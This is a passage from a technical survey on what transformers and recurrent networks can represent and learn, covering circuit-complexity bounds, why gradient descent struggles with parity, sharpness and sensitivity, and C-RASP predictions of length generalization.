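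Another is to track arbitrary permutations of five objects. For example, given five cups in a row, labelled A to E, and a long list of instructions such as "swap the cups in places 1 and 2", the task is to give the final order. The order of the instructions matters, unlike the order of the bits in PARITY, where a count is enough. Swapping places 1 and 2 and then places 2 and 3 gives BCADE, while the same swaps in reverse order give CABDE.

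TC0 circuits can track four cups even though order matters there too, so order alone does not make the task too hard for them. The rearrangements of four objects can be broken down into a short chain of simpler counting problems. No such chain exists for five objects, and tracking them is as hard as any problem in NC1.

Five cups have only 120 possible orders, so an automaton with 120 states can track the cups through any list of swaps. The task is therefore regular, which is the lowest level of the Chomsky hierarchy. A recurrent network can also do the task by storing the current order and updating it after each swap. Dyck-1 is one level higher, yet a two-layer transformer can recognize it, so the hierarchy ranks these two tasks in the wrong order for transformers.

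The TC0 bound applies only to a single pass. A transformer that writes out enough intermediate steps and reads them back can in principle carry out any computation. Altabaa and colleagues also note that transformers with fixed precision cannot recognize some languages in TC0, so a language's membership in TC0 does not guarantee that there are weights with which a transformer can recognize it.

### Precision and width

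Changing the numerical precision leaves the TC0 bound in place but greatly changes what theorists can prove about recurrent networks. In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a recurrent network of fixed size can be Turing-complete, meaning it can carry out any computation a computer can, given enough time.

Their proof stores unlimited data in the digits of a single number. In a simplified decimal version, 0.31 stands for a stack with 3 on top of 1. To add another 3, the network divides by ten and adds 0.3, which gives 0.331. To remove it, the network multiplies by ten and subtracts 3. Two such stacks can simulate a Turing machine's tape. But a standard 64-bit number holds about 16 decimal digits, so adding a seventeenth item erases the first. Strobl and colleagues cite this work as a case where unlimited precision makes recurrent networks look more powerful in theory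 than they are in practice.

Weiss and colleagues (2018) studied what recurrent networks can do with finite precision and one step per symbol. They found that the LSTM, a popular design, can count up to the largest number the computer can represent, because its update can add 1 to a stored number or subtract 1 from it. The GRU, another popular design, can't count in this way because its update is a weighted average of the old value and a new one between −1 and 1, which keeps the stored value within that range.

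A simple attempt to count with such averages fails because a step up and a step down do not cancel. A value that starts at 0 and moves a tenth of the way towards 1 reaches 0.1, but moving a tenth of the way from there towards −1 takes it to −0.01 instead of back to 0. Dyck-1 requires every closing bracket to cancel an opening one exactly, so the LSTM has a natural method for it that the GRU lacks.

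*Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits* (2021) shows that transformers with average-hard attention can recognize any language if they calculate with exact fractions and there are few limits on the function applied at each position. With floating-point numbers, the kind computers use, the same transformers can recognize only languages in TC0. If the number of bits is fixed, each of the equal attention weights rounds to zero on a long enough string, and the PARITY construction fails at its first step.

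Width, the number of values a network stores at each position or in its memory, also matters. Bhattamishra studies a task called index lookup, in which a network reads a string and then a position number, and must output the symbol at that position. A recurrent network reads the whole string before it gets the position number, so its memory has to hold the whole string. There are $2^{1000}$ strings of 1,000 bits, and a memory with fewer possible states could not distinguish them all. At a given precision, the width therefore has to grow in proportion to the string's length.

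A one-layer transformer can use attention to find the right position, and its size needs to grow only about as fast as a power of the logarithm of the input length. This advantage depends on the task, since Bhattamishra also proves a limit on one-layer transformers for certain bracket languages, which recurrent networks can represent with far fewer resources.

### Limited lengths

An upper bound can rule out a general solution, but it is poor evidence about any particular length. Suppose a transformer gives the right order of the cups for every list of up to 30 swaps. If TC0 and NC1 differ, it must go wrong at infinitely many longer lengths, because a TC0 circuit family could correct a finite number of mistakes with a stored table. But the proof does not show where the first mistake occurs, and it could be far beyond any list anyone will use.

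Swaps can be combined in pairs, then the results in pairs again, so 32 swaps take five rounds and 1,024 take ten. If each round needs a fixed number of layers, a transformer with a few dozen layers should have enough for quite long lists. If such a network fails on 30 swaps, the TC0 bound is therefore probably not the reason.

A construction shows only that an architecture can represent a task. It does not show that training will find the constructed weights, or that a trained network that succeeds at the task uses them. Constructions for PARITY with soft attention exist, so a trained transformer cannot be failing at PARITY because the architecture is generally unable to represent it, though that particular network might have too few layers or an unsuitable position code.

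A network with a general method can fail on long inputs because the position codes are unfamiliar or because it has too few layers. The pairing method works on any list of swaps, but a network with layers for only ten rounds cannot finish it on more than 1,024 swaps.

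## Why training misses solutions the architecture can represent

Even when an architecture can represent a solution, training can miss it for at least three reasons. The gradient may depend so little on the target that it gives no useful direction. The solution may be so fragile that slightly different weights compute something else. The objective, the number that training tries to lower, may be lower for a network that makes mistakes than for the solution.

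### Gradients that barely depend on the target

Suppose somebody secretly chooses some of the positions in a $d$-bit string and labels each such string by whether it has an odd or an even number of 1s in those positions. If the chosen positions are 1 and 3, the label of 110 is "odd", because position 1 holds a 1 and position 3 holds a 0. There are $2^d$ possible choices, and PARITY is the one that includes every position.

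Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained networks with one hidden layer on parity labels. The layer was wide enough to represent all $2^d$ parities of $d$ input bits. Accuracy after a fixed number of training steps still fell as $d$ grew, and at around 30 bits the networks did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

Each labelled string gives one equation about which positions count, and a standard method, Gaussian elimination, can usually recover all 30 from a few dozen random strings, so a shortage of examples does not explain the failure. Bhattamishra lists three reasons why learning can be hard: too few examples, a search that no efficient algorithm can complete, and a model that cannot represent a good answer. None applies here, so the difficulty must come from gradient descent itself.

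Let $p(x)$ be the network's output for the string $x$, let $h(x)$ be the correct label, coded as +1 or −1, and let $g(x)$ be the rate at which the output changes as one particular weight $w$ increases. If $F$ is half the average squared error, then

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial w} = \mathbb{E}[\,p(x)\,g(x)\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,h(x)\,g(x)\,]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all strings. Only the last term depends on the target. It measures the correlation between the labels and $g$.

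Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all strings, so they are uncorrelated. Some position counts towards only one of them, and flipping the bit there changes that parity's label but not the other's. This groups the strings into pairs, and the two parities agree on one string in each pair and disagree on the other. Uncorrelated functions behave like perpendicular directions in space. Just as the squares of an arrow's coordinates add up to the square of its length, the squares of $g$'s correlations with all $2^d$ parities add up to at most the average of $g^2$. With a billion parities, nearly all the correlations must therefore be tiny.

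Adding up over all the weights gives the bound that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathcal{H}, F, w) \;\le\; \frac{G(w)^2}{|\mathcal{H}|} \;=\; \frac{G(w)^2}{2^d}$$

The left side is the variance of the gradient over a random choice of target from the family $\mathcal{H}$, which here contains $2^d$ parities. $G(w)^2$ bounds the average squared size of the gradient of the network's output. With 30 bits, the family has about 1.07 billion parities, so the choice of target typically shifts the gradient by at most $G/32{,}768$. With 100 bits, the shift is less than $G/10^{15}$. The bound holds for every architecture and every setting of the weights, so a deeper or wider network does not help unless its $G$ is exponentially large.

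### The parity of all the bits

The bound does not apply to PARITY on its own, because it compares the gradients for different possible targets, and there is only one when the target is known to be the parity of all the bits. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state that the difficulty comes from the random choice of positions, and note that a suitable recurrent network can learn the full parity.

The older bounds imply only that, for every algorithm, some parity is hard to learn. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) point out in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that this doesn't explain why standard networks also have trouble learning fixed parities. They prove the stronger result that training a network with one hidden layer by gradient descent with small random perturbations fails on any fixed parity that involves enough bits.

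This kind of failure still depends on the starting weights. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2024) proved in *Learning High-Degree Parities* that a two-layer network learns the full parity efficiently when each hidden-layer weight starts at +1 or −1 at random. When those weights are drawn from a normal distribution instead, the same network does no better than guessing after any polynomial number of steps.

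The ±1 weights work because they let each hidden unit compute a count. When the input bits are also coded as +1 and −1, each product of a weight and a bit is +1 or −1, so the sum of the products determines how many of them are −1. For any given unit, whether that number is odd or even either always matches the parity of the input or is always its opposite. The output layer then only has to learn to map the sums to the parity. In one version of the result, a single step of gradient descent on the output weights is enough. With normally distributed weights, the sum no longer corresponds to a count. The proof for ±1 initial weights allows only small changes to them, of a size proportional to $1/d$.

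Training can miss a solution without getting stuck in a local minimum, a setting of the weights that is better than its neighbours but worse than the best. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs in pairs up a tree, and proves that no misleading minimum of the relevant kind blocks the full parity. Yet from one half-learned setting, every downhill path has order at least $n/2$ for $n$ bits, which roughly means that the error at first falls no faster than the distance moved raised to the power $n/2$. For 40 bits, a move of 0.1 would lower the error by something like $0.1^{20}$, which gradient descent has no practical way to detect.

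### Average sensitivity

A second obstacle does apply to PARITY itself, at least in transformers. It depends on average sensitivity, the measure from the proof that one layer is not enough for PARITY. With $s(x,f)$ for the number of single-bit flips that change $f$'s answer on the string $x$, the formula for strings of length $n$ is

$$\mathrm{as}_n(f) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{x \in \{0,1\}^n} s(x,f)$$

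On five bits, PARITY has the highest possible value, 5. For MAJORITY, a flip matters only when the vote is close:

| Number of 1s | Number of strings | Flips that change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |

The total is 20 × 3 = 60 flips over 32 strings, an average of 1.875. The gap widens on longer strings because one value grows like $n$ and the other like $\sqrt{n}$.

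### From sensitive functions to fragile weights

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, argue that a transformer whose output is sensitive to its input bits must also be sensitive to its weights. Because attention takes averages, flipping one bit of a long string barely changes what later layers receive. To compute PARITY, a transformer has to magnify this tiny difference enough to reverse its answer.

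It can do so with very large weights or with layer normalization, which divides a list of numbers by their spread. If the numbers are nearly equal, the spread is close to zero and the division magnifies their differences enormously. Hahn and Rofin call the combined magnification across all layers the blowup. They prove that

$$C \cdot \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Blowup}^2] \;\ge\; \frac{\mathrm{as}_n(f)}{\sqrt{n \log n}} - \frac{H}{n}$$

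where $C$ depends on the size of the weights and $H$ is the number of attention heads per layer. For PARITY the right side grows almost as fast as $\sqrt{n}$, so longer strings need larger weights or more blowup. For MAJORITY it does not grow.

Blowup depends on near-cancellation, which makes a network fragile. In a simplified case, suppose a layer has to pass on a signal of $+1/n$ for odd strings of length $n$ and $-1/n$ for even ones, which normalization rescales to +1 and −1. If a slight change to a weight adds 0.001 to the signal, the signals at length 10 become 0.101 and −0.099, and the answers are still right. At length 10,000 they become 0.0011 and 0.0009. Both are positive, so normalization rescales both to +1 and the network gives every string of that length the same answer.

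To measure fragility in general, Hahn and Rofin move the weights $\theta$ a small distance $\rho$ in a random direction $\Delta$ and average the squared change in the output $T$:

$$L_{\rho,n}(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{\|\Delta\|=\rho}\big(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x) - T_\theta(x)\big)^2$$

They call this sharpness because a solution where it is high sits at the bottom of a steep, narrow hole in the error. They prove that sharpness on very long strings is at least about $\mathrm{as}_n(f)/n$, however small the distance $\rho$. The proof covers transformers that answer +1 or −1 and are wide enough for their depth, as typical ones are. For MAJORITY this lower limit shrinks to zero. For PARITY it is close to 1, the squared change from replacing the network with one that always outputs 0, halfway between the two answers.

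Their experiments agree with the theory at much shorter lengths. They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starts for each function and length. Among the runs that succeeded, sharpness rose steadily with length for PARITY. Sharpness was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose for MAJORITY and for FIRST, which reports the first bit. In 39 successful runs on 25-bit PARITY, sharpness jumped when the error dropped to zero, as one would expect if training had settled in a narrow minimum.

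The theory also predicts what transformers do when the training examples fit more than one function. Hahn and Rofin labelled the 1,024 ten-bit strings with a random function, trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the strings, and let them label the rest. The completed functions had lower average sensitivity than the originals, and new transformers trained on them reached flatter solutions.

The theorem is limited as an explanation of failed training. It applies to very long strings, and only to transformers in which every position draws on the whole string. It also describes the shape of the error around a solution without proving that gradient descent cannot get there, and the successful runs show that it sometimes can. Still, Altabaa and colleagues found transformers that failed to fit even their training data on PARITY, which they took as a sign of a problem with optimization rather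 than expressive capacity.

*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) links sharpness to one way of computing parity, in which a transformer first counts the 1s. The small network at each position must then turn that count into an output that alternates between "odd" and "even" as the count rises. With more bits, the output alternates more times, which requires larger weights and makes the error more sharply curved.

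### How much room a solution occupies

Another way to describe a fragile solution is by the volume it occupies in the space of possible weights. In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) study this volume for transformers that must be right at every length by a fixed margin. They count the strings with zero sensitivity, where no single bit flip changes the answer. MAJORITY on five bits has 12 such strings, and the number grows exponentially with length, while PARITY has none.

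Kövér and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost surely has many low-sensitivity strings once the strings are long enough. The weights that compute a function with too few zero-sensitivity strings therefore have zero volume, so random initialization has zero probability of selecting them. Kövér and colleagues conjecture that the weights for MAJORITY have positive volume, because transformers learn it reliably.

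Zero volume does not settle what training can do at ordinary lengths, even for functions such as PARITY that have been described as provably unlearnable. The bottom of a bowl is a single point with zero volume, but a ball still rolls very close to it. Transformers learn FIRST well in experiments, although its solutions also have zero volume. The average sensitivity of FIRST is only 1, but flipping the first bit always changes the answer, so no string has zero sensitivity. A model close to a perfect solution can be right on every string tested, even if it would be wrong on some others.

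### Tasks without partial clues

Average sensitivity applies when the inputs are strings of bits and one function gives the correct answers. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) propose the globality degree, a measure that applies to any distribution of examples. It is the smallest number of input symbols that, together with the total count of each symbol, give some usable information about the answer. Information is usable if, as inputs get longer, it shrinks no faster than a fixed inverse power of their length. If the degree is high, a network that picks up on a few symbols improves its predictions too little to guide its training.

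In the cycle task, the main example, the input lists the connections between $2n$ points, which form either one ring of $2n$ points or two separate rings of $n$. The learner must decide whether two marked points are in the same ring. For $n = 3$, the points form either a hexagon or two triangles. Any pattern of two connections is equally likely in both cases, so two connections give no clue. In general, a learner has to combine at least $n$ connections to do better than guessing.

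Abbe and colleagues conjecture that a standard transformer can efficiently learn to do better than guessing if and only if the globality degree stays below a fixed limit as inputs grow. They proved one direction for a variant of the cycle task with either one ring or three, for transformers that start from normally distributed weights. In experiments with transformers of 10, 25 and 85 million weights, the amount of training needed to learn the cycle task rose roughly exponentially with $n$. The smallest transformer could not learn it for $n = 7$ or more within 100,000 steps, each using 512 new examples.

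The choice of training examples greatly affects what a network learns. A transformer trained on the same question about random graphs with 24 points and 24 connections reached about 80 per cent accuracy after some 2,000 steps. But it had learned to use shortcuts, such as the fact that points with many connections are usually connected to each other. On new graphs without those clues, its accuracy fell to chance.

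Globality and sensitivity lead to different predictions about whether a transformer can learn PARITY. The parity of a hidden subset of $k$ positions, where $k$ is at most half the input length $n$, has globality degree $k$, because any smaller set of bits carries no information about the answer. The parity of all the bits depends only on the number of 1s, so it can be computed without identifying individual positions. Abbe and colleagues therefore expect that some standard transformer can learn the full parity by averaging the bits in its first layer and memorizing the right answer for each of the $n+1$ possible averages.

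The two theories are compatible because they concern different kinds of success. In the globality conjecture, the transformer can be new and larger for each string length, and it only has to do better than guessing. Hahn and Rofin's theorem is about what happens to a single transformer as the strings get longer. A table of $n+1$ answers might be easy to learn for 20-bit strings but no help with 40-bit ones.

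### When the objective favours the wrong network

Even a search that always finds the network with the lowest error can miss the correct network, because an incorrect one may have lower error. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) tested this in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* with the language $a^nb^n$, which contains the strings ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. A network reads one symbol at a time and predicts the next. Once the first b appears, a network that has counted the a's can predict the rest of the string with certainty.

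An LSTM built by hand can tell when a string of $n$ a's followed by $n$ b's should end, for every $n$. One of the three numbers in its memory goes up by 1 at each a and down by 1 at each b, and the string should end when that number returns to zero. Many of the weights are large, such as 127, because an LSTM multiplies its memory at each step by a value between 0 and 1, and only a large weight pushes that value very close to 1. If the value were 0.99, the count would shrink by 1 per cent at every step.

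They then trained networks of the same design in 3,360 ways, varying the number of examples, the seed, the starting weights and the usual precautions against overfitting (fitting accidents of the training examples). The best network, trained on strings with $n$ up to 21, was correct up to $n = 72$, but from $n = 73$ it began to accept strings with one b too few. Over all $n$ up to 1,500, it got 77.3 per cent of the predictable symbols right.

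Lan and colleagues compared the scores that different objectives give to the hand-built and trained networks to find out whether a better search would have helped. Two of the objectives add a penalty for large weights to the prediction error. L1 adds up the weights' absolute values, and L2 adds up their squares. The table gives the lowest score the researchers found near each network, and lower is better. Early stopping ends training when results on held-out strings stop improving.

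| Objective | Hand-built network | Best trained network | Best trained without early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error only | 0.358 | 0.358 | 0.357 |
| Error plus 0.1 × L1 penalty | 250 | 16.7 | 18.5 |
| Error plus 0.1 × L2 penalty | 37,200 | 42.3 | 58.0 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 | 5,870 |

The network trained without early stopping has a slightly lower prediction error than the perfect one, but its test accuracy is only 65 per cent. Some string lengths are more common in a random sample than they should be, and a network can lower its error by matching those chance frequencies. Penalties for large weights, which are meant to prevent this, make things worse here because accurate counting uses large weights.

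Only the description-length objective ranks the hand-built network first. It adds the bits needed to describe the network to the bits needed to describe the data using the network. It encodes each weight as a fraction, and simple fractions take fewer bits. The weight 2/5 takes 13 bits, while 401/1000 takes 41. A whole number such as 127 therefore takes few bits, although its L2 penalty is 16,129.

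Moving a weight from 0.4 to 0.401 lengthens its description from 13 bits to 41, but gradient descent needs an objective that changes smoothly. It therefore cannot minimize the objective that Lan and colleagues found to favour the right network. They explored only small regions around each network, and they concede that another perfect network with a good L1 or L2 score might exist elsewhere.

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) extended the test to six languages, including Dyck-1, in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*. They started the search at a perfect network to see whether it would stay there. Gradient descent can't be used with description length, so they used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps those with better scores. For Dyck-1, the final network's error on test strings was 0.1 per cent above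 the ideal with description length, 7.5 per cent with L1, 10.7 per cent with L2 and 15.1 per cent with no penalty.

Much of that gap came from letting the search add new parts to the network. When the search could change only the weights, the three standard objectives ended 1.1 to 1.3 per cent above the ideal for Dyck-1, and for $a^nb^n$ they did about as well as description length. Description length also fell short on a language with two kinds of bracket, where it found a much shorter network whose test error was 2 per cent above the ideal. Gradient descent with the standard objectives also drifted away from perfect starting weights on all three languages where Abudy and colleagues could apply it, so the problem is not limited to genetic search.

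### What better conditions can achieve

Gradient descent can learn functions like parities if it starts from the right weights. Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that the right starting weights let it match any efficient learning algorithm. Their starting network works like a small computer, with some weights serving as memory. Training uses one example at a time, and each update changes the memory as the chosen algorithm requires. If that algorithm is Gaussian elimination, the network learns the parity of a hidden subset.

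This does not contradict the bound on parity gradients, because that bound applies to gradients averaged over all strings. A gradient from one string contains details of that string, and averaging mixes these details together, leaving almost no information about the target. Abbe and Sandon prove that when gradients are fully averaged and have even exponentially small noise, a network of polynomial size cannot learn hidden parities in a polynomial number of steps, whatever its starting weights.

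The universality theorem shows that suitable starting weights exist, much as the PARITY construction shows that suitable final weights exist. The designer does not need to know the target, but has to build a learning algorithm into the network before training begins, which nobody does in practice. Still, the theorem implies that any proof that gradient descent fails on a learnable task has to assume something about the starting weights, the noise or the number of examples in each step.

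More recently, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) studied which targets ordinary training should find easily in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*. They replace gradient descent with an idealized learner, Guess & Check, which draws random weights until a network fits all the training examples. Guess & Check is more likely to find solutions that occupy a large volume of weight space, and other researchers have argued that gradient descent has a similar bias. If a small transformer can compute a function, many settings of a large transformer's weights can compute it too, so the function occupies a large volume. The number of examples Guess & Check needs therefore grows with the product of the two transformers' widths, rather than with the square of the larger width, as in the standard analysis.

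Henry and colleagues also find that the length of the examples can matter more than their number. Below some threshold length, two different functions may give the same answers on every string, so no amount of data can distinguish them. At or just above the threshold, the strings that distinguish them are extremely rare. With two symbols and a threshold of 20, the researchers' bound requires about a million times as many examples at length 20 as at much greater lengths.

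These guarantees cover transformers with fixed precision and no positional encodings. Such a transformer behaves like an automaton that never returns to a state it has left, but PARITY requires switching back and forth between "even so far" and "odd so far". The favourable theory of volume therefore applies to simpler functions but not to PARITY.

Learned capacity therefore depends on the starting weights, the data, the objective and the number of steps and examples. With everything else fixed, changing the starting weights from normally distributed to ±1 can determine whether a network learns the full parity, and changing the training graphs can determine whether a transformer finds a shortcut. The number of steps matters because most of the hardness results only rule out learning in a polynomial number of steps. A hidden parity over ten bits has just 1,024 possible targets, so even a search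 exponential in the number of bits takes little compute. A claim that transformers cannot learn parity should specify which parity, the input length and the training conditions.

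## Predicting which solutions extend to longer inputs

After training on short inputs, transformers can perform some tasks on much longer inputs, but fail at others when the inputs are only slightly longer. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to predict from the task whether a transformer will succeed on longer inputs. They began with RASP, a programming language from 2021 whose operations correspond to what a transformer layer can do. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. But it allows arithmetic on position numbers, which a network is unlikely to learn in a general form. For example, training on positions 1 to 20 does little to make a network represent half of position 50 correctly.

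Zhou and colleagues therefore cut the language down to RASP-L, where the L stands for "learnable". Its values are small whole numbers. A program may compare two positions or step to a neighbouring one, but may not add or halve positions. Their conjecture is that a fully trained transformer will probably handle longer inputs under three conditions:

- A single transformer can perform the task at every length.
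- A short RASP-L program describes the solution.
- The training examples are varied enough to rule out any shorter program that would fail on other inputs.

The conjecture comes from a toy model in which transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits their examples.

Transformers trained to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 50 numbers were almost perfect on sequences of 100. They also handled longer inputs when sorting, finding the most common symbol, and copying strings without repeated symbols. All these tasks have short RASP-L programs. Zhou and colleagues found no such programs for ordinary addition, PARITY, or copying strings with repeated symbols, and the networks failed on longer inputs for these tasks. On PARITY, they did no better than chance on inputs just five symbols longer than those in training.

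The restriction on positions rules out keeping track of an exact place in the string, which a network has to do in the copying task where symbols repeat. In the task where no symbol repeats, the network can instead find its latest output symbol in the original string and write the symbol that follows it.

Zhou and colleagues also used the conjecture to improve results. They wrote sums with the digits reversed and added markers to show which digits belong together, which makes the program much shorter. Most networks trained on more than 40 digits could then add 50-digit numbers, even with the longest possible carries. With markers but the usual digit order, networks handled long carries only after training on examples with more of them.

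Zhou and colleagues call their conjecture "phenomenological", meaning that they use it to predict which tasks transformers learn and don't claim that the weights implement the RASP-L program. RASP-L had no complete formal definition, so nobody could prove that a task lacked a program, and a programmer who failed to find one might simply have missed it.

### A language for counting

C-RASP, which Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced in 2024, is simple enough for such proofs. A program is a fixed list of lines, and each line computes a value at every position of the input, using only that position and earlier ones. Some lines give a number, usually a count of the positions so far where an earlier line was true:

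$$C(i) = \#\{\, j \le i : P(j) \text{ is true} \,\}$$

Some lines of a program are true or false. They check which symbol is at a position, compare two numbers, or combine earlier lines with "and" and "not". Programs can also add and subtract counts. A program accepts a string if its last line is true at the string's last position.

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a seven-line program for Dyck-1. The table shows the program's values at each of the four positions in a matched string and an unmatched one.

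| Line | "(())" | "())(" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Opening brackets so far | 1, 2, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1, 2 |
| 2. Closing brackets so far | 0, 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2, 2 |
| 3. Violation: line 1 is less than line 2 | no, no, no, no | no, no, yes, no |
| 4. Violations so far | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| 5. No violations: line 4 is zero | yes, yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, no, no |
| 6. Balanced: line 1 equals line 2 | no, no, no, yes | no, yes, no, yes |
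| 7. Accept: lines 5 and 6 are both true | no, no, no, yes | no, yes, no, no |

The last value in line 7 is the program's answer, so the program accepts "(())" and rejects "())(". The "yes" at position 2 of "())(" is also correct, because the string up to that point, "()", is matched.

A compiler can turn any C-RASP program into a transformer that counts with attention and makes comparisons with the small network at each position. The compiled Dyck-1 program is close to the hand-built bracket matcher. Line 4 counts violations, which depend on other counts, so the program has depth two.

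Lines 1, 2 and 6 alone make a shorter program that only compares the two totals. This program fits Li and colleagues' training set because the set contained no strings like "())(". The conjecture's third condition therefore fails for that set, and the conjecture doesn't predict how the networks will handle longer or unfamiliar strings. The toy model implies that every network should have learned the shorter program, but some of the networks with two or three layers learned to match brackets instead. Networks therefore have at most a tendency to learn the shortest program.

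### Why PARITY has no program

A C-RASP program can compute MAJORITY in three lines, which count the 1s, count the 0s and compare the totals. No C-RASP program can compute PARITY. Huang and colleagues prove this by looking at what a program can do with a string of only 1s.

On an all-1s string, a line that just checks the symbol has the same value at every position. The count of a line that is always true goes up by 1 at each step, and the count of one that is always false stays at zero, so any sum or difference of these counts is linear in the string's length. A linear function crosses a threshold at most once, so a comparison changes its answer at most once. After that point, counts that depend on the comparison are also linear. The argument repeats for each level of nesting, so beyond some length the program must accept every all-1s string or reject every one. The correct PARITY answer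 changes with each additional 1, so the program cannot compute PARITY at every length.

Huang and colleagues also allow programs to check whether a position is, say, even, or what symbol is a fixed distance back. A program that can identify even positions can solve PARITY on strings containing only 1s, so the proof also has to put each 1 inside an identical block of 0s. The blocks are long enough that nearby symbols are the same for every 1, and their length is a multiple of every cycle the program can check, so the program can't tell the 1s apart. The straight-line argument then applies to the number of blocks.

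Transformers with suitable weights can compute PARITY but C-RASP programs cannot, so C-RASP covers only part of what transformers can express. Chiang and Cholak's construction computes PARITY by marking the position whose number equals the count of 1s, which no C-RASP program can do.

A task can have low average sensitivity and still have no C-RASP program. One example is deciding, for a string of 0s, 1s and 2s, whether the last symbol other than 2 is a 0. An automaton only has to store the most recent 0 or 1. In a random string, changing one symbol rarely changes the answer, because it can do so only if every later symbol is a 2. Yet Huang and colleagues proved that this task has no C-RASP program, so C-RASP and average sensitivity give different predictions about it.

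### A learner that prefers simple transformers

Huang and colleagues proved part of the conjecture for an idealized learner that stands in for training. For each $n$, the learner considers all transformers that can read up to $n$ symbols and are correct on every input of up to $n/2$ symbols. It gives each a complexity score and picks one whose score is within $1/n$ of the lowest.

The score increases with the number of layers and heads, the bits of precision and the size of the weights. It also includes a penalty, summed over all distances, for attention that depends on the distance between two positions. Without this penalty, a network might behave well at the distances in its examples and unpredictably beyond them.

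The theorem implies that if a task has a C-RASP program, then for every $n$ above some length $N_0$, the learner's choice is right on all inputs of up to $n$ symbols, even though the learner saw only inputs of up to $n/2$ symbols.

The proof works by elimination. Compiling the program gives a correct transformer for every $n$. The scores of these transformers never exceed a fixed limit, so the score of the transformer the learner chooses doesn't either. Only finitely many algorithms have scores within that limit. Each wrong one fails on some input, so once the examples are long enough to include a failure of each, only correct algorithms remain.

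This learner is very different from gradient descent. For $n = 100$, it must be correct on more than two quadrillion binary strings. It searches all possible transformers perfectly and minimizes a score that ordinary training does not use. Huang and colleagues argue that the usual random starting weights tend to keep the distance penalty low, so training may have a similar preference. But they prove nothing about gradient descent and give no value for $N_0$.

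The theorem therefore describes a capacity between expressive and learned capacity. Suitable weights must exist, and preferring simplicity must select them from short examples alone, but no training procedure has to find them. Training can fail even when preferring simplicity would select the right network, as it did for the LSTMs of Lan and colleagues.

The guarantee also supports predictions of success better than predictions of failure. For addition and for copying arbitrary strings, Huang and colleagues prove that the score of a correct transformer must keep rising with length, so no single algorithm of limited complexity can handle every length. For PARITY, they prove only that no C-RASP program exists, and they leave open whether the transformers in their theorem can do more than C-RASP. Experiments support the prediction that transformers will fail on PARITY, but the theorem does not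 establish it.

### Testing the prediction

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of up to 50 symbols and measured their accuracy at lengths 101 to 150. An answer counted as correct only if the network got every step right. On eight algorithmic tasks, including MAJORITY, PARITY, sorting and addition, the results matched the predictions. Of 17 regular languages from an earlier benchmark, the networks succeeded on the 13 that have C-RASP programs and failed on the four that provably have none.

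Older measures of complexity predicted the results less well. Dot-depth, for example, ranks certain regular languages by how many levels of nested operations it takes to describe them. The transformers succeeded on a language of dot-depth 12, which consists of brackets nested up to 12 deep, but failed on one of dot-depth 2, the task about the last symbol other than 2.

This agreement covers only 17 languages, so it could partly reflect the choice of benchmark. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, made a larger test possible by finding an algorithm that decides whether a regular language has a C-RASP program. They applied it to 125 languages, then trained transformers without position codes on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. The transformers stayed almost perfectly accurate on languages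 with C-RASP programs, but their accuracy on the others usually collapsed soon after length 50.

Even similar languages can differ in whether they have a program. The language of strings made by joining copies of "ab" and "bbaa" has one, but the language made the same way from "ab" and "aabb" does not. In both, two positions inside the longer block can have the same balance of a's and b's, which makes them hard to tell apart.

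In the first language, the b's are one ahead after "b" and again after "bba". A program can count how often a b has led to that balance and how often an a has. Each complete "bbaa" adds one to both counts and "ab" adds nothing, so the difference between the counts distinguishes the two places. In the second language, the a's are one ahead after "a" and after "aab". The same method fails because every "ab" adds one to only one of the counts, so the difference grows with each "ab". Yang and colleagues' theory shows that no other program works either.

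For each language, they selected the network settings that did best on the longest strings. They then tried up to 1,000 seeds until five runs were perfect at the training lengths, and their main comparison shows the best of these. This makes the failures more convincing, since even the best run did not extend to longer inputs. The successes show only that training can find a general solution, and a typical run may do worse. Researchers have also reported results that seem to contradict the C-RASP prediction.

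### How long the examples must be

An unspecified $N_0$ does little to help someone decide how long the training strings should be. Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, therefore look for a length that depends on the complexity of the correct answer. Their learner sees every labeled string up to some length and returns the simplest program that fits. It is guaranteed to be right once the strings are long enough to reveal any difference between two programs up to that complexity. No learner can guarantee success with shorter strings, because two programs that differ on longer strings could still fit all the examples.

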